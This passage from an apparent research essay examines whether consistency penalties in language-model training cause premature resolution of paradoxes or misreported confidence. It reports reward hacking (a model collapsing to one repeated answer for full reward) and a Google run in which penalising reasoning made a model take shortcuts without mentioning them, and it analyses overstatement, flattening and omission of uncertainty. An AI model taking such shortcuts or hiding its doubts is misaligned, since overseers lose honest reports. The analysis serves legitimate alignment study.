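| Priest's Logic of Paradox | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only certainty avoids the penalty. A person who accepts classical logic but has no idea what to say about the liar paradox incurs a penalty for her honesty, and followers of Kripke and Priest incur a larger one. Burns and colleagues designed the original method for questions with well-defined answers, such as whether cats are mammals, so this is no objection to it. On such questions, a confident probe is usually more informative than an uncertain one.

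The loss also compares a claim only with its own negation. If a probe assigns each heap claim a probability of 0.85 and each negation 0.15, the loss is 0.0225 per question, and it falls to zero if the probe becomes certain of all three claims. Rewarding confidence can therefore make a paradox worse when the consistency term doesn't compare the conflicting claims with each other.

Even on ordinary questions, features other than truth can satisfy the two terms. Burns and colleagues' probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after adjusting for any bias towards yes or no. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent feature a probe can find may not be the knowledge researchers want. On a philosophical question, for example, a probe might track which view most authors in the training text hold. That feature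 would usually reverse between "Yes" and "No", just as truth does.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues tried to overcome this problem with internal coherence maximization, a labelling method that rewards labels for predicting one another as well as penalising contradictions. For each statement, the model reads all the other statements with their labels and gives a probability to that statement's label. The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so a set of labels scores well if the model gives each label a high probability based on the rest.

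Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and repeatedly picks a statement to label or relabel. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, then repairs any contradiction by trying the consistent labels for the contradictory pair. It keeps every change that improves the overall score and, at first, some that don't, which helps it recover from a bad start.

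The method works well on questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. Wen and colleagues credit mutual prediction for most of this performance. Removing the contradiction count made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on comparisons of chatbot responses it led the search to give every statement the same label nearly every time.

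For the three heap claims, the contradiction count is zero even if all are labelled "true", because the method checks only pairs. The result depends on whether the model detects the conflict when it predicts the labels.

Suppose the model does not notice that the three claims are inconsistent. If two claims are labelled "true", it gives the third an 85% chance of being true. If one claim is labelled "false", it gives each of the other two a 70% chance of being true. Three "true" labels then score 3 ln 0.85 ≈ −0.49, while two "true" and one "false" score 2 ln 0.7 + ln 0.15 ≈ −2.61, so the search ranks the inconsistent labels higher.

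Now suppose the model does notice that the claims conflict. When two claims are labelled "true", it gives the third only a 10% chance of being true, and when one claim is labelled "false", it gives each of the others a 90% chance. Labelling all three "true" now scores −6.91, while labelling two "true" and one "false" scores −0.32, so the search will label one claim "false". It can't record that each claim has a probability of about 2/3, because every label is either "true" or "false".

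Which claim the model denies depends on what it learned from its original training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which internal coherence maximization and related methods succeed when the pretrained model's expectations closely approximate the process that generated the data. Wen and colleagues illustrate the limit with a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem suggested this rule, and the method did no better than guessing. We do not know whether a model's idea of a good solution to the sorites is any closer to the right one.

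### A judge with 57 rules

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies a practical problem with the same structure as the preface paradox. Developers often use one model to judge whether another model's response breaks any of a list of rules. They can ask about each rule separately or about the whole list at once, and the two methods should agree.

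Liao and colleagues gave six judge models 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. A judge could say that a response violated a rule, that it did not, or that it was unsure. The researchers scored these verdicts as 1, 0 and 1/2. They counted a judge as inconsistent whenever

$$Y_C \neq \max\big(Y_{1},\, Y_{2},\, \dots,\, Y_{57}\big),$$

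where $Y_C$ is its verdict on the whole list and $Y_1, \dots, Y_{57}$ are its verdicts on the separate rules. One violation should therefore make the overall verdict "violation". If there are no violations but the judge is unsure about at least one rule, it should be unsure about the list. Kripke's construction treats "A or B" in the same way. The metric ignores how doubts accumulate, so a judge should be just as "unsure" about 57 doubtful rules as about one.

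The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of cases with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. They read the rules differently depending on which others they saw. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against regulated advice, it judged that a response advising a parent to try melatonin for a 10-year-old "for a few weeks" broke that rule. When it saw all 57 rules, it found no violation. Random variation between answers was not the main cause of the inconsistency, since taking the middle verdict of five attempts gave similar results. The judges could also combine verdicts correctly. When they had to assess every rule in a single answer, their overall verdict nearly always matched their verdicts on the individual rules.

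The researchers then trained Google's Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdicts on a list of rules match its separate verdicts on each rule. Its inconsistency on new cases fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. As intended, it changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate ones. They say that training the separate verdicts to match the overall ones would have been equally valid. They could not determine which verdicts to trust from the requirement of consistency alone. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also became much more consistent, but afterwards it found a violation in almost every case.

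They also reduced the inconsistency by rewriting the rules without changing the judge. The two best revisions made some terms more precise and stated which rules take priority. They resolved the inconsistency in 17.8% and 21.4% of new cases, and introduced a new one in about 4%. Philosophers often treat a paradox the same way, by making a claim more precise until it no longer conflicts with the others.

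### The preface case under the same metric

Consider a judge that is 95% confident, for each rule, that a response satisfies it. If the rules are independent, the probability that the response satisfies all of them is

$$0.95^{57} \approx 0.054.$$

The judge should return "no violation" for each rule, since each of these verdicts has a 95% chance of being right, and "violation" for the whole list, since that verdict has a 94.6% chance of being right. These verdicts follow the same pattern as the beliefs of Makinson's author. The metric counts them as inconsistent because it expects the verdict on the whole list to match the highest score given to any rule, and all 57 rules scored zero.

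The judge could become consistent by marking the whole response as free of violations, but that verdict would almost certainly be wrong. It could mark a particular rule as broken, despite assigning a 95% probability that the response followed it. Or it could mark at least one rule and the whole list as "unsure", which would hide how likely a violation is. If the judge reported probabilities instead, they would be coherent, like the philosopher's. The calculation again assumes that violations of different rules are independent, but rules such as "be concise and conversational" and "be thorough but efficient" clearly overlap. With enough overlap, "no violation" could be the better overall verdict.

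Liao and colleagues mostly observed the opposite inconsistency, in which judges found violations of individual rules and then cleared the response under the whole list. Doubts about many separate verdicts cannot excuse this, because a response is at least as likely to violate some rule on the list as to violate any particular one. The judges were also inconsistent when there were only two rules. Our 95% confident judge would be consistent in that case, saying "no violation" about each rule and about the pair, because the probability that a response satisfies every rule falls below one half only with fourteen or more rules. Some of the leniency might be defensible, since lawyers also interpret a provision in light of the surrounding text, but most of it looks like a fault that training should correct.

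The reward that the researchers used for this training treats the preface case differently from their metric. They collected two separate verdicts on each rule from the untrained judge. If $a_i$ is the fraction of its verdicts on rule $i$ that are not "violation", the consistency reward for saying "violation" about the whole list is

$$1 - a_1 a_2 \cdots a_{57}.$$

If the judge is 95% confident about each rule and so always says "no violation", every $a_i$ is 1. The reward for an overall verdict of "violation" is then 0, and training would push the judge towards the wrong answer. But if the judge reflects its doubt by saying "violation" 5% of the time for each rule, the reward for the same overall verdict averages 0.946. Whether training favours the answer of Makinson's author therefore depends on whether the judge's answers vary to reflect its doubts.

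## Would penalties make models settle paradoxes too early?

Liao and colleagues had to choose which of their judge's verdicts to change, because consistency gave no reason to prefer either kind. When a model under a consistency penalty meets a paradox, nobody makes that choice for it, and it may give up whichever claim is easiest to give up. That would be premature resolution, which means giving up one claim of a paradox without a good enough argument.

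### The cheapest change

Consider three claims about free will that cannot all be true:

- People are sometimes morally responsible for what they do.
- Nobody is responsible for an action unless they could have done otherwise.
- Nobody could ever have done otherwise.

Suppose a model affirms them in 95%, 80% and 60% of conversations, roughly in line with the authors in its training text. Training usually charges a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formula, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use for their analysis, developers maximise

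$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a weight. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new answers have moved from the old ones. If a model used to affirm a claim at rate $p$ and now always denies it, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $-\ln(1-p)$.

| Claim that the model gives up | How often it affirmed the claim | Cost of always denying it |
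|---|---|---|
| People are sometimes responsible | 95% | 3.00 |
| Responsibility requires that we could have done otherwise | 80% | 1.61 |
| Nobody could ever have done otherwise | 60% | 0.92 |

Giving up any one of the claims removes the conflict, so the gain is the same in every row. A strong enough penalty will therefore make the model deny that nobody could ever have done otherwise. If the training text had come from different philosophers and the rates of 80% and 60% had been reversed, the model would have dropped the link between responsibility and alternatives instead, even though the arguments about free will would have been the same. How many authors accept a claim is some evidence about whether it is true, but a gap of this size could easily reflect which books and websites the developers collected.

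The model would then have to change related answers too. If it gave up the claim that nobody could ever have done otherwise, it would come under pressure to revise what it says about physics, prediction and the brain. If a user later offered a good argument for the claim, agreeing would conflict with a dozen of the model's other answers. Further training may not help much either. If the model now affirms the claim in only 1% of conversations, the penalty for returning to always affirming it is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, five times the penalty for giving it up.

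### Training on majority agreement

This is a prediction from the formula. The closest experimental evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have rewarded models for repeating their own most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, as this training continues, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is true.

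Suppose a model resolves the sorites paradox in favour of epistemicism 40% of the time, supervaluationism 35% and a degree theory 25%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the model will choose epistemicism about 96% of the time after five rounds, even though epistemicism started only five percentage points ahead and the model has considered no new arguments.

In mathematics, such training often works well at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a mathematics model for matching the majority of its own 32 attempts at each problem. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on new competition problems as before training. With two of the three training sets, it did as well as a copy that learned from the correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its performance peaked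 after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. It ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because its answers always agreed.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards that use no correct answers. Even with their most stable settings, training failed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in its original answer.

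Part of the problem may be that models reconsider less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, also rewarded models for confidence. One model's early gains came mostly from putting its answers in the required format. Ignoring format, it answered 291 of about 500 test problems correctly at the start, 289 after 20 steps and 261 after 40. Another model used words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal reconsideration, more than a third less often. A model that had received extra mathematical training kept improving, so the decline is not inevitable.

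### How much of this carries over to philosophy

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority training can help even when many of the majority answers are wrong. Developers update a model on many problems at once, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels have nothing in common, their effects cancel out, while the effects of the right ones add up. In one test, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems outside the training set, and majority training corrected 13 of those 66.

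Errors in the rewards stop cancelling out when they share a pattern. Wilson and colleagues compared the direction in which a set of rewards pushes a model with the direction in which correct rewards would push it, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). When they made 20% of the rewards wrong at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they instead reversed 20% of the rewards by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. With 31% reversed by the same rule, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

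They expect self-training to do worst on subjects with widely shared misconceptions, and philosophy may well be one. If classical logic does not apply to vague words, a model that assumes it does will make the same mistake about heaps, baldness and tallness, and its errors will all be in the same direction. The same is true of a model that wrongly doubts classical logic.

The damage is also much harder to notice in philosophy. Shafayat and colleagues could have stopped training near the peak by checking the model on the 1% of problems for which they had answers. They also prevented the collapse by taking the majority answers from the original model throughout training, but on a paradox this would still train the model towards the answer it gave most often at the start.

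A model that said yes to every philosophical question would contradict itself, so a penalty that compares answers to different questions is harder to satisfy with a single stock answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that rewarding agreement across reworded questions kept training stable, while performance declined sharply under plain majority voting. A complete collapse therefore seems less likely in philosophy, but the strengthening of initial preferences seems more likely to carry over because it does not depend on the subject.

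Results outside mathematics are mixed. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two chatbot responses was better, using agreement among a model's present and past verdicts. One model's average score rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 after training on human labels. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks and rewarded them for judging consistently whether they could do those tasks. The models became better at recognising unanswerable questions. But they also began inventing tasks that were too simple or too complicated, because their judgments of these agreed more often, and the researchers had to filter them out. A model that writes its own philosophical test questions might similarly learn to avoid the ones on which its views conflict.

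### Consistent answers about something else

A model could also become consistent by settling on something other than the truth. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search on the assumption that few features in a language model are as consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero loss under this method by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. If a probe gives the "Yes" version probability $h$ and the "No" version $1-h$, both terms of the loss are zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

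The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to questions about whether film reviews were positive. Many probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the researchers instead added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review.

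Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency conditions would solve this, because models can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be consistent too. These experiments trained only probes, so they are indirect evidence about penalties. But they give us a reason to expect that a model penalised for inconsistency might adopt the views of whichever consistent school is most prominent in its training text.

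### Infinitesimals and Bohr's atom

Giving up a claim too early would matter less if inconsistent assumptions were useless anyway, but two famous theories suggest otherwise. Seventeenth-century mathematicians found the slope of the curve $y = x^2$ by considering an infinitely small step $dx$:

$$\frac{(x+dx)^2 - x^2}{dx} = 2x + dx = 2x.$$

Dividing by $dx$ assumes it is not zero, but dropping it at the end seems to assume it is zero. George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734), mocking such quantities as "ghosts of departed quantities".

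Either quick fix would have ruined the method. If $dx$ is zero throughout, we are dividing by zero. If it is never zero, the answer is $2x + dx$, which is not quite the slope. Mathematicians went on using infinitesimals very successfully until the nineteenth century, when they rebuilt calculus on limits. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson developed a consistent theory of infinitesimals in which $dx$ is never zero and the last step rounds $2x + dx$ to the nearest ordinary number. On his account, the mistake was to treat that rounding as an exact equality.

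Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is the other case. According to classical electrodynamics, an electron circling a nucleus should give off energy and spiral inwards almost at once. Bohr assumed that electrons in certain orbits give off no energy, but still used classical physics to calculate the orbits. His model correctly gave the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and physicists built on it for more than a decade before quantum mechanics replaced it.

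In *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), the philosopher Peter Vickers doubts that scientists believed the inconsistent sets of claims philosophers attribute to them. Bohr openly denied that classical electrodynamics held for electrons in these orbits, so he did not believe both that the electrons must radiate and that they do not. For the calculus, Vickers separates the procedure from the attempts to justify it. "Divide by $dx$, then drop it" is an instruction, which cannot be true or false, and people could follow it without being sure why it worked. Leibniz, one of the inventors of the calculus, called infinitesimals useful fictions.

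If Vickers is right, these cases give little support to the view that inconsistent *beliefs* can be rational. They still matter here, because a penalty would be based on what a model writes, whatever it believes. A model that treated $dx$ as nonzero in one line and as zero in the next would lose reward even if it regarded both as working assumptions. However, these theories are famous because they succeeded, and there may have been many other inconsistent theories that only wasted people's time.

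### The case for applying pressure

Defenders of penalties can draw a different lesson from the calculus, because Berkeley was demanding consistency and the theory of limits eventually supplied it. Logic offers an even better example. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that Frege's system led to a contradiction about the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. By 1908, Russell and Ernst Zermelo had each published a system designed to avoid the contradiction, and most mathematicians now use a descendant of Zermelo's. Logicians who were content to live with the contradiction would have had much less reason to build either system.

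Tolerating inconsistency can also excuse laziness. A student who contradicts herself in an essay could always say that she noticed the inconsistency and decided to keep it. Developers who accepted this excuse from a model would struggle to tell whether it had thought carefully. The accuracy argument also doesn't justify keeping an inconsistent set as small as the three claims about free will. Smith's idea of keeping beliefs as placeholders suits someone who is still inquiring, but a model may need some pressure to inquire at all.

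Defenders can add that there is often a good reason why one change is easier to make than the others. W. V. Quine recommended that when our beliefs conflict with experience, we make the revision that disturbs the rest least. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* puts this idea in mathematical form. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability according to the original model, and shows that the most coherent set also has the shortest description, given what that model has learned. Choosing that set is therefore rather like preferring a simple theory to a complicated one.

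There is experimental support too. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* reports that rewarding models for giving the same answer in different languages raised their average accuracy in mathematics by 7.8 to 21.7 percentage points, although accuracy fell in a few languages. Wen and colleagues used their consistency-based labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and it performed about as well as one trained with human supervision. These results are impressive, but they come from subjects the original models already knew a good deal about, and we cannot assume that models know as much about paradoxes.

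### Finding an argument or only removing the conflict

Both sides want models to notice contradictions and look for the faulty premise, but they disagree about whether a penalty would make models look for it. Frege's first response to Russell shows why this is uncertain. The second volume of Frege's book was already in press, so he hurriedly added an appendix that weakened one of his principles just enough to block Russell's contradiction. Logicians later showed that the weakened principle still leads to a contradiction if there are at least two objects. Russell's own solution, the theory of types, included a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. If the penalty depended only on whether the known contradiction remained, Frege's repair would have scored as well as Russell's theory.

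A penalty for inconsistency might still encourage good arguments if thinking a problem through is the model's easiest way to reach consistent answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied what models learn from scarce data, unreliable rewards and rewards based on their own outputs. The models that improved on new problems were those whose written reasoning supported their answers. Others earned perfect rewards sooner but learned little that transferred, even though their outputs remained more varied. So keeping a model's answers varied is not enough to ensure that what it learns transfers. It helped to train a weaker model on worked examples of explicit reasoning before applying the rewards.

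Developers could instead reward the argument directly, but then someone has to judge it. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues let a model judge its own arguments, it became more decisive but not more accurate.

Developers should be able to test which of these effects a penalty has by training several copies of a model on texts that present the same arguments about free will but contain different proportions of authors on each side, and then applying the same penalty to each copy. If the copies give up different claims, each dropping the one that was least popular in its texts, the penalty is rewarding the easiest change. If they all give up the same claim and offer the same good argument, the defenders of penalties have a strong case. Mathematics would allow a stricter test, because developers could plant one false premise among several true ones and make the false one the most common in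 the training text. A model that looks for the mistake should find it, while a model that makes the easiest change will keep the false premise and give up a true one.

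## Would penalties make models misreport their uncertainty?

Developers can calculate a consistency penalty only from a model's answers. Suppose a penalised model stops affirming that nobody could ever have done otherwise. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the model's belief about free will has changed or only its answers have. A change in belief can be premature, but the model would still be reporting what it believes. If only its answers have changed, it is misreporting its judgment.

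Suppose the model's underlying confidence in the three claims about free will is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. These add up to 2.3, which is incoherent because the claims cannot all be true, so the total should be at most 2. If the model bought a ticket on each claim at these prices, with each ticket paying $1 if its claim is true, the seller would collect $2.30 and pay out at most $2, for a guaranteed profit of at least $0.30. To avoid the penalty, the model could reconsider and become less confident in at least one claim, or it could keep its judgment and misreport it in any of three ways.

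| | People are sometimes responsible | Responsibility requires alternatives | Nobody could have done otherwise | Guaranteed profit from $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Overstatement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Omission | 0.9 | 0.8 | No answer | 0 |

Penalising inconsistent yes-or-no answers encourages a model to overstate its confidence and hide its doubts, as does rewarding confidence. A model can satisfy a penalty that applies only to incoherent probabilities by flattening them to 0.5 for every claim, which is coherent but hides which claims it finds more plausible.

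Omission is harder to notice, because everything the model reports is accurate. But a listener who hears 0.9 and 0.8 and assumes that the model is coherent will infer that its confidence in the remaining claim is at most 0.3, when it is 0.6. A model in the position of the philosopher with thirty views could assert all thirty and omit only its expectation that at least one is false. Its answers would then be consistent, and it would seem to think that it had made no mistakes.

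### Whether there is a judgment to misreport

All this assumes that a model has a judgment separate from what it reports. Some critics argue that a language model has no such judgment because it only predicts which words come next. But a system can have a single aim and still need beliefs to achieve it. A chess player who cares only about winning has to know where the pieces are, and keeping track of what is true could similarly help a model predict text. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do this.

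Researchers often infer a model's judgment from its token probabilities. They ask it to answer "T" or "F" and read the probability it gives each letter before it picks one. If a model states a confidence of 0.9 but gives "T" a probability of only 0.6, that doesn't establish that 0.6 is its real confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes conflicting findings about which of the two measures is better calibrated, and reports that the result can depend on how researchers compare them.

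A model's stated confidence and a separately calibrated measure of its confidence each seem to capture only part of a richer internal signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used simple formulas to predict both measures from the model's internal activations just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the calibrated measure, and much of what they explained about each measure was independent of the other. The activations predicted whether the model was correct only a little better than chance, so the signal is not hidden knowledge of the right answer.

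A model's choices are another way to find out what it thinks. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 when the market gives it 0.5 should bet that the event will happen. In every version of the experiment, each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and in many versions the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

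A model could reasonably learn something from the market, but that would move its 0.7 towards 0.5, not below it. When the researchers changed how the models should value their winnings, the direction of the bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9. This suggests that the bets were guided by something fairly stable that the models' reported confidence did not capture.

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong. If a model's confidence is meaningful, the model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 for this on short factual questions when the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, and 0.64 when they measured it by sampling the model's answers repeatedly. So whether the model appeared to defend its confident answers more or less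 often than its doubtful ones depended on how they measured confidence.

Those models are now old, but Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a range that included the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about what to do. They then inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

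For the most capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. A single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power in the best models. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions changed more when the researchers described the same choice as a bet.

A model misreports its confidence if the confidence it reports differs from the degree of confidence that best predicts its other answers and choices. For example, if a model reports a probability of 0.5 that insects are conscious, but gives their suffering no weight when it advises farmers about pesticides, the 0.5 is probably a misreport. This definition is less helpful for the liar paradox, because hardly any choice depends on whether the liar sentence is true.

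A penalty also needs to allow for variation in honest reports. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A model that reports 0.7 in one conversation and 0.5 in another may be reporting its uncertainty accurately in both.

Consistency training would make misreports harder to detect. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that separates honesty from accuracy, attributes a belief to a model when its answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass this check more often, which is some evidence that they have beliefs. But a consistency penalty trains a model to pass the check, so passing would then be much weaker evidence that the model holds the belief.

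There is also evidence that a model's answers can agree without reflecting a stable judgment. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's belief stayed the same as the text continued. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that a model could not fail through ignorance. Models with extra training on code and mathematics were more consistent but made more logical mistakes. Researchers also cannot simply look inside a model to find out what it believes, since Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about models' beliefs.

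### When a penalty falls on what a model writes

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that training at Google accidentally changed what a model wrote about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. A penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small experimental run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about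 as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

This evidence bears on philosophical beliefs only by analogy. Shortcuts can earn a model reward whether or not it mentions them, so training can encourage shortcuts while discouraging any mention of them. A model gains nothing comparable by continuing to hold a claim about free will without saying so. Even in Google's run, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end.

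But it could be easier for a model to change only what it reports than to change its judgment. To really give up a claim about free will, it would have to revise related views too, but it could stop asserting the claim by changing a few sentences. The closest parallel in Google's run is omission, because the model stopped volunteering information that would have counted against it.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests how a model's reports might separate from its judgments. The paper examined Llama-3-8B layer by layer before and after training it to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, the model stated high confidence in many of its wrong answers, as it did in its correct ones. Training lowered its stated confidence in wrong answers, mainly by sharpening the late steps that turn its internal state into a stated number. A penalty that rewarded inaccurate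 reports might act on the same steps and make the stated confidence less accurate.

Developers could test this by applying a consistency penalty to a model's stated views and checking whether those views still predicted its advice. They would need to know how good the model's reports were before the penalty, since many are already poor. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions mostly chose from a few high confidence scores when answering scientific questions, and that the scores had no correlation with accuracy. If a model overstates its confidence after a penalty, the penalty may not be the cause.

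### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can also make reports more honest. The usual method relies on a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring stated confidence that gives the best expected score to someone who reports exactly the confidence she has. Squared error is an example. If her credence in a claim is $p$ and she reports $q$, she should expect an error of

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

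Her report doesn't affect the last term, so she does best by setting $q$ equal to $p$. Some rules that look equally sensible are not proper. Suppose her credence is 0.6, and we score her by the absolute difference between her report and the truth.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the distance rule she does best by claiming to be certain.

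Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied squared error to language models. Let $c$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $q$ be the confidence that the model states. Their reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

An answer with a probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average if the model reports $p$ as its confidence. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. Without the reward for correctness, it could give an answer it knew to be wrong, report a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score.

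The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions about supplied paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, so uncertainty was often justified. After ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training.

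The new reward also made the model more coherent, although it didn't involve comparing one answer with another. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a question of the kind it had trained on, its confidence in them added up to about 1. On other kinds of question, the total often exceeded 1, and the model could still be highly confident in contradictory answers. So where developers can check answers, they can get some of the benefits of a consistency penalty by rewarding accurate confidence.

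A model can be well calibrated and still flatten its reports, however. Suppose it gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each. If it reports 0.6 every time, its confidence matches its overall accuracy, but nobody can tell which answers to trust. Its average squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.15 if it reports 0.9 for the easy questions and 0.3 for the hard ones. The more informative reports score better, but the model can learn this only if it tries them.

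*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this problem with the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The model's confidence stayed clustered at a few high values, and it rarely gave low confidence to wrong answers, so training had few examples of justified doubt to reward. The model reduced its total penalty without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A preliminary round of training roughly doubled the number of different confidence values the model tried and made its confidence more informative.

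### Scoring confidence without an answer key

The three heap claims have no answer key, so nobody can calculate these scores for them. The liar sentence is even harder to score, because on Kripke's account it is neither true nor false, and a developer who entered 1 or 0 as its truth value would be rejecting that account.

Developers could score a model's confidence against something else, but this would change which reports are rewarded. Suppose they score its confidence that we should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem against the opinion of a randomly chosen philosopher. If 40% of philosophers would take both boxes, the model does best by reporting 0.4, even if it has found a decisive argument for taking both. If developers score it against its own answers on other occasions, it does best by reporting how often it gives each answer.

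The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's reported confidences can be calculated without knowing which claims are true, but it is not a proper scoring rule. It is zero for every coherent set of reports, so a model whose confidence in each of the three heap claims is really 2/3 would be penalised no more for reporting 1, 1 and 0 than for reporting its real confidence.

The remaining hope is that a model trained to report its confidence honestly on ordinary questions will do the same on open ones. The improvement that Damani and colleagues found on six other sets of questions is encouraging, but all of those questions had known answers. Even in mathematics, calibration does not always carry over from one set of problems to another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) fitted corrections to models' confidence on one set and tested them on another.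 Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard generally made it worse on GSM8K. We do not know whether training on ordinary questions would improve or worsen calibration in philosophy.

Better calibration may not bring a model's reported confidence closer to whatever guides its choices. Pal and colleagues tested seven models and measured the correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how closely its bets matched its reported confidence. The correlation ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how they measured confidence and what they told the models to maximise. With so few models, these figures are compatible with no relationship.

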